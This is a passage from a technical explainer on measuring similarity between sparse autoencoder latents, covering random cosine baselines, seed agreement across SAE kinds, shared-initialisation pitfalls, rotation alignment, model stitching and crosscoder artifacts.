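Comparing encoder vectors instead can give quite different results, because a latent's encoder vector has to detect when its decoder direction is present while ignoring other directions that overlap with it.

For example, suppose an SAE trained on a two-dimensional layer has one latent with the decoder direction (1, 0) and another with (0.6, 0.8). An encoder vector proportional to (1, −0.75) detects the first without responding to the second, because its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is zero. If a second SAE also learns (1, 0), but its other latent has the direction (0.6, −0.8), the encoder vector that avoids interference is proportional to (1, 0.75). The two latents for (1, 0) then have a decoder cosine of 1 but an encoder cosine of only 0.28, even though each encoder vector detects (1, 0) without interference from the other latent in its SAE.

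Two latents with a high encoder cosine are sensitive to similar directions, but they don't necessarily activate on the same inputs. Activation also depends on each latent's constant term and, in an SAE that keeps only the k largest activations, on how strongly the other latents respond.

In many SAEs, each latent's encoder and decoder vectors start out equal because the training code copies the encoder's initial weights into the decoder. The vectors can diverge during training, but Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder cosines were still strongly correlated across matched latents in their SAEs.

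### How similar random directions are

The cosine between two random directions in D dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√D, which is about 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M's residual stream. To derive this, we can rotate the axes so that one direction is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other direction, and its mean is zero by symmetry. The squares of that direction's D coordinates add up to 1, and every coordinate has the same distribution, so each square averages 1/D. The standard deviation is the square root of that average.

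As with correlations, keeping the best of F candidates raises the score that chance can produce. In so many dimensions the cosine is close to normally distributed, and the probability that a normal variable lies more than x standard deviations above its mean is roughly e^(−x²/2). Among F random candidates, we should expect about F·e^(−x²/2) to lie that far out. This number falls to one when x = √(2 ln F), so the best cosine is about

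√(2 ln F / D)

With 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, this comes to 0.16. The approximation runs slightly high, and the true average is nearer 0.14.

The number of latents has little effect on this baseline, because it enters through a logarithm. Doubling it to 32,768 raises the baseline from 0.159 to 0.165. The number of dimensions matters more. An SAE with 131,072 latents on a layer of 4,096 dimensions has a baseline of only 0.08. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared SAEs from different seeds on a small transformer with 128 dimensions. Their mean maximum cosine similarity reached 0.73, which was 2.44 times the random baseline of about 0.30.

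Researchers commonly call two latents the same if their cosine is above 0.7. In 768 dimensions this is more than 19 standard deviations above zero, so random directions will never reach it in practice. But being more similar than chance is a weak requirement. At a cosine of 0.7, the second direction consists of 0.7 times the first plus a component of length 0.71 at right angles to it, so the shared and unshared parts are about equal in size. If we replaced one direction with the other while the latent's activation was z, the reconstruction would move by z√(2 − 2 × 0.7), or 0.77z, compared with z if we deleted the latent.

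Under this threshold, two latents that both match a third may also fail to match each other. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so two latents can each have a cosine of 0.7 with the third and be at right angles to each other.

Written explanations give some independent support for a threshold in this region. Song and colleagues paired the latents of two SAEs, had a language model explain each latent from the text that activates it, and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.2 for pairs with cosines between 0.11 and 0.19, 4.1 between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.3 above 0.58. Each average covers only 20 pairs. The top group also includes everything up to near-identical directions, so we can't tell from its average whether pairs at exactly 0.7 have similar explanations.

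### How many latents two SAEs share

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations on each input, on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents. They trained both on the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed for the starting weights. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of one SAE with those of the other, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

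Only 42% of the latents met this definition. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, reported about 53% for two TopK SAEs in a post on the same question. The cosines fell into a high group and a low group, so most latents had either a clear counterpart or nothing close. Comparing against SAEs from more seeds increased the share of latents with a counterpart only slowly. In a larger comparison, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the eight others.

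Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that explanation could tell activating from non-activating text with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the other SAE might not learn that the layer distinguishes these citations.

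Far fewer latents may count as shared across seeds when their encoders must also agree. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied the same definition to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. When the encoder and decoder started with matching weights, as is usual, 48% of latents had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some latent in another SAE, but only 1.7% met the strict definition. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, under 10% of latents passed the decoder cosine threshold and under 2% met the strict definition.

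In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents when they had more latents or allowed more to be active at once. Longer training increased the overlap.

A test on artificial data suggests one reason for the effect of size. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The one-to-one score was 0.95 between an SAE and the true features, but 0.77 between two SAEs. An SAE with more latents than features can represent the same feature in several slightly different ways, so two SAEs may represent it differently. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, however, because the comparison with the true features uses only the 80 best-matching latents, while the comparison between SAEs pairs all 160.

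Song and colleagues also tried the opposite case, with 800 true features and only 80 latents. Both scores fell, to 0.75 and 0.60. Real language models are probably closer to this case, since they seem to represent far more features than an SAE has latents. Two SAEs may simply have learned different subsets of those features.

The effect of training length suggests that some published SAEs would agree more if they had been trained longer. On the small transformer Liu studied, which had learned arithmetic modulo 113, SAE reconstruction stopped improving by the twentieth pass through the data, but the average decoder cosine between seeds kept rising for more than a thousand passes. It is natural to stop training when reconstruction levels off, but that may be long before the directions settle.

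How often a latent is active is also a guide, though only a rough one, to whether it will reappear in another SAE. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, latents active less than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most active ones. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest latents were the least likely to have a counterpart, but many of their unmatched latents were active more often than the latents found in every SAE.

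Finding the same direction in two SAEs trained with different seeds is useful evidence that a feature is real, but it isn't proof. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data with 512 known features. Latents that were more similar to their counterparts in another SAE tended to match a true feature more closely, with a correlation of 0.625. But about 5 to 15 latents in each SAE closely matched their counterparts in other SAEs without matching any true feature well. These latents were rarely active.

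### Whether TopK SAEs agree more or less than others

Paulo and Belrose reported that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which discourages activity by adding up all the activations and charging for the total. They compared the two on GPT-2 and found the same ordering when they controlled for how many latents were active. Song and colleagues found the reverse. They trained several kinds of SAE on the residual streams of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and TopK had the highest PW-MCC on both:

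| Kind of SAE | How it limits activity | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the k largest activations on each input | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | L1 penalty, with a separate switch for turning each latent on | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | Sets activations below a learned threshold to zero | 0.49 | 0.74 |
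| Standard | L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The conflict was easy to overlook at first because *Position*, the 2025 preprint of the same work (Song, Muhamed and colleagues), attributed Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% to standard SAEs. Those SAEs were TopK, and the 2026 version no longer makes this attribution.

The two studies' scores are hard to compare. PW-MCC averages decoder cosines, while Paulo and Belrose counted latents that passed a threshold on both encoder and decoder. Song and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia-160M were also half as large, which should have increased the agreement between them. About 83% of their TopK pairs had decoder cosines above 0.58, so the agreement was not confined to a few excellent matches. But none of this explains why the two studies ranked the kinds of SAE in opposite orders, since each study used one measure for all of them.

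The most plausible explanation involves dead latents, which are never or almost never active. Training hardly changes a dead latent's direction, so it stays close to its random starting point and would not be expected to resemble any direction in another SAE. If 40% of an SAE's latents were dead and had an average cosine of 0.1, and the rest averaged 0.75, the overall score would be 0.49. Brzozowski and Chung report that Paulo and Belrose raised this possibility in the public discussion of their paper, where they noted that several other groups had found SAEs with an L1 penalty to be stable.

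Song and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. Their standard and JumpReLU SAEs had many more dead latents on Pythia-160M than their TopK and Gated SAEs. The Gated SAEs also have an L1 penalty, but they had few dead latents and scored almost as high as BatchTopK. This suggests that the standard SAEs' low score isn't due to the penalty itself. Comparing only active latents would test the explanation directly.

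How Song and colleagues tuned their SAEs may also have contributed. They tried several settings for each kind and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. This shows how consistent each kind can be, but not how consistent it is at a given sparsity. The best TopK SAE on Pythia-160M allowed 20 active latents, the fewest they tried, and Paulo and Belrose had found that TopK SAEs agree more when fewer latents are active. On Gemma-2-2B, the best TopK SAE allowed 80.

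Each side also offers a theoretical reason for its result. Paulo and Belrose point out that the TopK rule is discontinuous, since a tiny change in an activation can move a latent out of the top k and switch it off completely. This discontinuity may give training more separate solutions to converge to.

Song and colleagues rely on a theorem about sparse sums. Suppose that no two different combinations of at most k latents add up to the same activation vector, and that the data contain a sufficiently rich set of combinations. If two SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly using at most k latents for each activation vector, their decoder directions must be the same, apart from order and scale. A TopK SAE meets the limit of k latents by design.

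The conditions on the data are much harder to meet. The theorem's set of combinations has k × C(F, k)² members, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from F. With 16,384 latents and k = 20, this is more than 10^130, but the SAEs were trained on only 500 million tokens. Song and colleagues accept that the theorem guarantees nothing for real language models. They got the predicted result on artificial data. Compared with the true features, the TopK SAE scored 0.97 and the standard SAE scored 0.63. But that test had only 16 features, and they gave the TopK SAE the correct value of k.

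The evidence so far doesn't support a general ranking. TopK SAEs can be very consistent when tuned for consistency, and SAEs with an L1 penalty can look inconsistent because many of their latents are dead.

### When the starting point produces the agreement

Two SAEs can also end up with similar directions because they started with them. Archetypal SAEs provide the main example. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) designed them to make dictionaries, the sets of decoder directions that SAEs learn, more reproducible. An ordinary SAE may move its decoder directions anywhere. An archetypal SAE first groups the activations into clusters and takes the centre of each, then requires every decoder vector to be a weighted average of these centres:

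D = WC

Each row of D is a decoder vector, which is a weighted average of the cluster centres in the rows of C. The weights in each row of W are non-negative and add up to one. A relaxed version lets each decoder vector move a limited distance away from this average. Brzozowski and Chung write that Fel and colleagues reported that archetypal SAEs from different runs were more alike at the end of training, and attributed this to the constraint.

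The constraint has some appeal because it ties every direction to real data and rules out directions that point far from anything the network produces. The runs also differed in the order of their data and the starting weights of their encoders, so the comparison did test whether the result holds despite those differences.

But Brzozowski and Chung point out that all the archetypal runs began with the same decoder. The clustering gave the same centres each time, and the code started every decoder vector exactly at one of them, so the average cosine between two runs was already 1 before training. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from different random directions and had to become similar through training.

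To separate the two effects, Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160M with the same cluster centres but random starting weights in W. The mean maximum cosine similarity between two runs began at about 0.12, close to chance, and reached about 0.65 after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts reached about 0.83, so the constraint seems to have slowed convergence.

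They also gave an ordinary TopK SAE the cluster centres as its starting directions. The table shows the average cosine after one-to-one matching, together with R², the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reconstructs. The image model is DINOv2.

| SAE | Cosine, image model | R², image model | Cosine, Pythia-160M | R², Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
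| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The ordinary SAE with a shared start agreed more across runs than the archetypal SAE and had better reconstruction. Brzozowski and Chung also removed the constraint from an archetypal SAE and got figures identical to those of the ordinary SAE. This is a useful check on their code but adds no new evidence, because an archetypal SAE without its constraint is an ordinary SAE that starts from the cluster centres.

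These experiments cover one layer of one language model and, for the image model, only pictures of rabbits. Brzozowski and Chung didn't search for better settings, and they acknowledge that the constraint may help under other conditions. But their argument about the starting point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If two runs start with the same directions, the similarity of their final directions can't show that training led both runs to them.

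Starting every SAE run from the same directions can be sensible for some purposes, such as retraining an SAE while keeping its old explanations. The resulting agreement between runs would be real and useful, but it would be weak evidence that the features belong to the network, because another equally reasonable starting point might have led to different ones.

The same issue can arise by accident. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 by cosine similarity, using SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, and they suspect that the good matches depended on the shared seed.

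A simple way to detect the problem is to plot the similarity between two runs throughout training. If the data make the two SAEs converge, the similarity starts near chance and rises. If it starts at 1 and stays there, the plot shows only that training left the directions where they were.

### How a large mean raises every cosine

The chance level of 0.16 assumes that directions are spread evenly around the origin, but activations often aren't. If their average μ is far from zero, the centre of almost every cluster is too, and any two centres point in somewhat similar directions whatever the clusters represent.

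We can estimate how strong the effect is. Write each centre as μ + v, where the vectors v have length s and are otherwise unrelated. The dot product of two centres is then about ‖μ‖², and the squared length of each is about ‖μ‖² + s², so their cosine is about

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + s²)

Brzozowski and Chung measured an average cosine of 0.362 between cluster centres for a layer of Pythia-160M. By this formula, a mean activation only about three-quarters as long as the typical deviation from it would produce that value. When they subtracted the mean from the activations before clustering, the average cosine fell to 0.002. For DINOv2, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001.

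Brzozowski and Chung describe the uncentred vectors as lying in a narrow cone around the mean. The average angle between them is still about 69 degrees, which is narrow only compared with random directions in the same space, nearly all of which are almost exactly 90 degrees apart. Even so, the cone would raise the best cosine similarity expected by chance among 16,384 unrelated vectors from about 0.16 to roughly 0.46. This is below the usual threshold of 0.7, but it could make a mean maximum cosine similarity of 0.5 look like substantial agreement when there is almost none.

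The effect on an SAE depends on where its directions lie. An ordinary SAE adds a constant vector to every reconstruction. This vector can account for the mean, so the decoder directions can spread out. An archetypal SAE on uncentred data has to build its directions from centres that all contain the mean. Fel and colleagues wrote that they had standardised their activations, which would have removed the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no standardisation step in the public code. Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean in their own experiments, so the results in the table above don't have this problem.

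### The choice of inner product

Standardising the activations would have removed the mean and also divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, which changes the angles between directions. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If we multiply the first coordinate by three, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity is 0.8.

The ordinary dot product is one of many possible inner products, which are rules for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The general form is

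⟨d, d′⟩ = dᵀ M d′

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. Setting M to the identity matrix gives the ordinary dot product, and stretching the first coordinate by three amounts to giving it a weight of nine. Every choice of M yields its own cosine.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that cosine similarities between the vectors learned by a recommendation system can be arbitrary. A simple recommendation system gives every user and every item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from their dot product. Multiplying one coordinate of every user's vector by ten and dividing the same coordinate of every item's vector by ten leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items. One common training objective doesn't determine which of these versions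 the system learns, so the cosines between items are arbitrary. Another objective does determine the version, but the cosines then depend on a penalty that the designer chose for other reasons.

The residual stream of a language model has no privileged basis, so the choice of coordinates is similarly arbitrary. Rotating the coordinates preserves the cosine similarity between any two directions, but stretching them by different amounts can change it.

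The choice of coordinates matters least when the cosine is close to 1. Two identical directions have a cosine of 1 under every inner product, so a pair at 0.99 will usually stay close to 1 in other coordinates, unless the new coordinates stretch the space extremely. A cosine of 0.5 is much less informative, because another choice of coordinates for the same network could have made it 0.2 or 0.8.

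The ordinary dot product does have one natural justification for SAEs. Training measures reconstruction error by ordinary distance, so the ordinary cosine determines how much the reconstruction would change if one latent's direction replaced another's. The change in the network's output would also depend on the later layers.

Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), proposed an inner product that puts the directions for concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the gender it refers to, at right angles. They called an inner product with this property a causal inner product. Under some further assumptions, they derived one from the output matrix, which contains a vector for each token in the vocabulary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of these token vectors, this inner product uses M = Σ⁻¹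 to compare two token vectors and M = Σ to compare two directions in the final layer's activation space.

With this choice, ⟨d, d′⟩ is the covariance between the two directions' logit weights over the vocabulary, and the cosine is their correlation. Two latents then count as similar if they raise and lower the scores of the same tokens, even if the ordinary angle between them is large. This choice is harder to justify for an SAE on an earlier layer, because logit weights leave out the effects of the layers in between.

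## Comparing directions between separately trained networks

Cosine similarity between the decoder directions of separately trained networks does not show whether two features are alike, because the networks' coordinates are unrelated. Before comparing features, researchers have to fit an alignment map between the two activation spaces or train a single dictionary on both networks.

### Rotating a network without changing its behaviour

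Consider a layer that computes its activation from an input x as h = W_in x, and suppose that the next weights turn this into y = W_out h. Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity. If we replace W_in with R W_in and W_out with W_out Rᵀ, the layer's activation becomes Rh, but the output is still

W_out Rᵀ R W_in x = W_out W_in x

We can also rotate the residual stream of a transformer without changing the network's output, provided that we rotate every matrix that writes to the stream and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it. Transformers usually normalise the stream before each read. The simplest version divides the activation by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which we can absorb into the next weights before rotating. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, counts rotations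 of the residual stream among the symmetries of a transformer, provided that these constants have been absorbed.

A two-dimensional case shows what this does to cosines. Suppose a network represents French text by the direction (1, 0) and legal text by (0, 1). A French contract produces the activation (3, 1), and the later weights (2, 1) turn this into a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 for some token. Now rotate everything by 90 degrees, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a). The activation becomes (−1, 3), the later weights become (−1, 2), and the score is 1 + 6 = 7, as before. The cosines between the original network and its rotated copy are:

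| | French in the copy, (0, 1) | Legal in the copy, (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| French in the original, (1, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Legal in the original, (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The two networks behave identically on every input, but someone relying on these numbers would conclude that the copy has no French feature and that the direction it uses for French text is the original's legal feature. Within each network, the French and legal directions are still at right angles. Some methods therefore compare the relations among each network's own features, which requires no alignment map.

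In two dimensions, a 90-degree rotation leaves every direction perpendicular to its original. A random rotation in a space with many dimensions leaves most directions nearly perpendicular to their originals. In 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a direction and its rotated version has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.044.

The symmetry shows only that rotated copies are possible, but there is good reason to expect training to produce them. Training code normally draws the starting weights from a distribution that rotation leaves unchanged, so a rotated start is as likely as the original, and plain gradient descent from it would produce a rotated copy of the original's final network. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, adjusts its step separately for each coordinate and may therefore favour some alignments with the axes. But it treats all the coordinates alike,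 so it does not push networks trained from different seeds to use the same axis for the same feature.

### Where the coordinates are partly fixed

The argument fails when a layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. For example, a function that sets negative numbers to zero turns the activation (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the activation by 90 degrees, we get (1, 3), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). The only changes that still leave the network's output the same are reordering the neurons and, for this particular function, scaling a neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor. We still can't compare raw coordinates between two such layers, but we only have to work out which neuron corresponds to which.

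Networks that share some of their weights may also share some directions. McCann tested this on a two-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream, trained to track nested brackets. Four copies received the first copy's trained embeddings and output weights, which stayed frozen while the other weights trained from different seeds. An SAE from the first copy worked perfectly on the others right after the embeddings, where the activations are identical by construction, but failed everywhere deeper in the network. The brackets task uses only nine meaningful tokens and six coordinates for position, so the shared input weights can fix at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. The output weights fix some more, but much of the space remains free to rotate. Two language models with shared embeddings for tens of thousands of tokens would have far more in common, but separately trained models don't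 normally share embeddings.

A base model and its chat version are the most important exception, because the chat model starts from the base model's weights. Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAEs usually transfer between the two. According to McCann, the residual-stream SAEs in their work needed only light further training.

Further training can change a network's coordinates a lot, even within one run. McCann compared two checkpoints of a Pythia-70M model at layer 3, one after 3,000 training steps and the other after 143,000. An SAE had an explained variance (R²) of 0.91 on the checkpoint it was trained on and −0.86 on the other. A negative value means the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the mean. After McCann fitted a rotation between the checkpoints, the negative score rose to 0.73.

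We can work out how far the axes had turned. For any rotation R in D dimensions, the squared distance from the identity matrix I is

‖R − I‖² = 2D − 2 tr(R)

where tr(R), the sum of the diagonal entries, adds up the cosines between each axis and its rotated version. McCann measured a distance of 16.81 with D = 512, which gives an average cosine of 0.72, or an angle of about 44 degrees. This is one layer of one training run, and McCann's post *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026) marks it as the most doubtful part of the work. Chat-tuning usually involves much less training than the 140,000 steps between these checkpoints, so raw cosines between base and chat models are probably more trustworthy. Still, it is worth checking an SAE's reconstruction on both models before relying on them.

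### Fitting a rotation

If two networks differ by a rotation, we can estimate it from their activations on shared inputs. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. It asks for the rotation that brings one set of points as close as possible to another when we know which point belongs with which:

minimise Σ_t ‖R a_t − b_t‖² over all R with RᵀR = I

Here a_t and b_t are the activations of the two networks on the same piece of input t. The solution takes five steps:

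1. Run the same inputs through both networks and record the activations.
2. Subtract each network's average activation from all its activations.
3. Add up the products b_t a_tᵀ over all inputs. This gives a D × D matrix C, which records how each coordinate in one network varies with each coordinate in the other.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition C = UΣVᵀ. Every matrix can be split in this way into a rotation Vᵀ, a stretch Σ along the axes by non-negative amounts, and another rotation U.
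5. Drop the stretch and keep R = UVᵀ.

To see why this works, expand the squared distance. The lengths of a_t and b_t don't depend on R, because rotations preserve length, so minimising the distance means maximising Σ_t b_tᵀ R a_t. That sum equals tr(UᵀRV Σ), or z₁σ₁ + z₂σ₂ + …, where the σ's are the stretches and the z's are the diagonal entries of UᵀRV. This matrix is itself a rotation, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every z equals 1, which happens when UᵀRV is the identity and therefore R = UVᵀ. (The result may include a reflection, which also preserves all lengths and angles.)

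In the two-dimensional example, suppose the original network's centred activations on four inputs are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The rotated copy's are (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The matrix C has rows (0, −2) and (8, 0), and its stretches are 8 and 2. Replacing both stretches with 1 gives a matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is the 90-degree rotation. Applying this rotation to the original's French direction gives (0, 1), whose cosine with the copy's French direction is now 1.

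For two SAEs, the aligned score is thus the cosine between R d and d′ instead of between d and d′. A high aligned score is fairly strong evidence that the features match, because a rotation can't change the angle between any two directions, so it can't align a few chosen features with their counterparts without moving the rest.

A low score is harder to interpret, because two networks could represent the same rare feature and still have an aligned cosine near zero. The stretches in Σ are large along directions in which the two networks' activations vary a lot together and small elsewhere. Where a stretch is close to zero, the data hardly constrain R, so noise determines how R maps those directions. A feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens contributes almost nothing to C, so R may map its direction to the wrong one unless it overlaps with the directions of more common features.

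The map can also overfit. A rotation of 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, and some of these will fit chance patterns in the sample if there are too few inputs. The usual precaution is to fit the map on one set of inputs and compute the scores on another.

### Affine maps between networks of different sizes

A rotation needs two spaces with the same number of dimensions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used affine maps instead, which multiply an activation by a matrix of any shape and add a constant vector. They trained one map from the smaller network to the larger and another back:

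h_large ≈ P h_small + p

h_small ≈ Q h_large + q

Training minimised the squared error of both maps. It also penalised round-trip error, so that mapping an activation up and then down would roughly recover the original. The researchers connected the pair of layers whose activations were most strongly correlated overall.

Stitching means running the first layers of one network, mapping the activation, and finishing the computation with the last layers of the other. Chen and colleagues did this for pairs of models from the same family. The table gives the average prediction error per token, where lower is better:

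| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The strongest result is for GPT-2, where starting in the small model and finishing in the medium one barely raises the error compared with using the small model throughout. Chen and colleagues take the results as support for a weak form of universality, in which models share features despite differing in size. The Gemma results fit this interpretation less well. Starting in the 2B model and finishing in the 9B model raises the error by 0.92 over the 9B model alone, so the stitched model typically gives the correct token only about 40% of the probability that the 9B model gives it.

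With the two maps, we can convert an SAE trained on the small network into one for the large network. We map the large network's activation h down with Q, apply the small network's SAE, and map the reconstruction back up with P. Every step is linear except the SAE's activation function, so together they form a new SAE on the large network. A latent with encoder vector w and decoder direction d becomes one with encoder vector Qᵀw and decoder direction P d. The two vectors need different maps because the decoder direction is part of the reconstruction, which P maps up, while the encoder vector is dotted with the mapped activation, and w · (Q h) = (Qᵀw) · h. With a rotation, Q is the transpose of P, so both vectors are multiplied by the same matrix.

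The transferred SAEs were better than random ones but much worse than SAEs trained on the large network. When transferred from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, they left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained. Part of this loss was unavoidable because the transferred latents can only detect and write directions in a subspace no larger than the small network's activation space, so they miss whatever the large network represents outside it.

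The transferred SAEs made good starting points, though. On Pythia-160M, training from a transferred SAE took 30% to 50% less computation than training from random weights to reach about 90% explained variance. The latents also ended up closer to where they started, so the finished SAEs can't be used to show that the two networks learned the same directions. If an SAE trained on the large network from a transferred start had directions that matched the small network's, the shared start could explain the match, as it did for archetypal SAEs.

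Some features transfer better than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, and classed a latent as structural if it activated on every version and as semantic otherwise. They scored each transferred latent by how closely its estimated contribution to the next-token prediction agreed between the two GPT-2 models. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. They found a similar split when they transferred steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour. They took vectors that make one Gemma model answer in a different language and mapped them to the other Gemma model. The mapped vectors worked nearly as well as that model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others.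 Results were better for more common languages, as we should expect if the map fits frequent directions well and rare ones badly.

Chen and colleagues fitted their maps to activations partly because this took less computation than fitting them to next-token prediction, which would have required running the training signal back through the later layers. Their choice also avoids a serious problem of interpretation, because a map trained on the task can produce any activation that leads to the right answer. Suppose we stitch two classifiers that sort pictures into ten categories. The map could read the category off the first network's activation, discard everything else, and produce whichever activation most raises the second network's probability for that category. The stitched classifier would be accurate even if the second network never produces such activations on its own. Its accuracy would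 show that the first network's layer contains enough information to identify the category, but not that the two layers have any other features in common. If we fit the map to activations instead, we can use task performance to check it, because the map wasn't trained to maximise that performance.

An affine map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it will fit at least as well as a rotation on the data used to fit them. But it can change the angles between features, so a good match is weaker evidence that the two networks arrange their features in the same way.

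### Dictionaries trained on several networks at once

Another approach is to train one dictionary on both networks from the start. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder for this purpose in 2024. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined a version that compares a base model with its chat-tuned copy. It processes the same text with both models, computes a single activation f_j for each latent from the two layers together, and reconstructs each model with its own set of decoder vectors:

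ĥ_base = b_base + Σ_j f_j d_j^base

ĥ_chat = b_chat + Σ_j f_j d_j^chat

Each latent has two decoder vectors, one for each network, which are paired because they share an activation. They don't need to be matched afterwards or aligned with a fitted map, so in principle the method also works for networks with unrelated axes or different widths. A universal SAE is a closely related design that gives each network its own encoder as well as its own decoder. It is trained to reconstruct every network's activations from the latents computed from any one of them, so a researcher can later read the shared latents from a single network.

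Both joint training designs assume that a shared feature activates on the same inputs in every network, whereas alignment maps test for similar directions. If two networks have features for French text that respond to somewhat different passages, the dictionary has to use either one latent that fits both imperfectly or separate latents.

The attraction for comparing models is that a feature found in only one of them should show up as a latent with only one useful decoder vector. Lindsey and colleagues measured this with the relative lengths of the two vectors:

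Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

The score is 1 if the base vector has length zero, 0 if the chat vector has length zero, and ½ if the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues call latents with scores above 0.9 chat-only, those below 0.1 base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared. A chat-only latent can still have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector.

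They found that the original crosscoder's training objective produces many chat-only latents for concepts that the base model also represents. The objective includes an L1 penalty, the sum of f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖) over the latents, which can produce these misleading latents in two ways.

The penalty can shrink the base model's decoder vector to zero even when the base model weakly represents the concept, an effect Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the latent's activation is 1, and the penalty is 0.3 per unit of length. For a concept of strength c, a decoder vector of length m contributes (c − m)² + 0.3m to the loss, which is smallest at m = c − 0.15, or at zero if c is below 0.15. The chat vector therefore gets length 0.85 and the base vector gets length zero, so the concept looks exclusive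 to the chat model.

Minder and colleagues use the term latent decoupling for cases where the crosscoder splits a shared concept between two latents. A single latent with two vectors of length 1 adds 2 to the penalty when its activation is 1. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that activate together on the same inputs add 1 each, for the same total. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the single shared latent, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine of 1.

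To detect these errors, they took each chat-only latent's chat direction and asked how much of it they would need in order to explain the base model's activations. This is an ordinary least-squares fit with the solution

β_base = Σ_t f(t) d_chat · h_base(t) / (‖d_chat‖² Σ_t f(t)²)

Dividing it by the same quantity for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. Computing the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and for its reconstruction error distinguishes the two problems. A decoupled concept appears in the reconstruction because other latents supply it, and a shrunken one appears in the error. The test places the chat model's direction in the base model's activation space, which makes sense only because the two are copies of one model. Separately trained networks would need their spaces aligned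 first.

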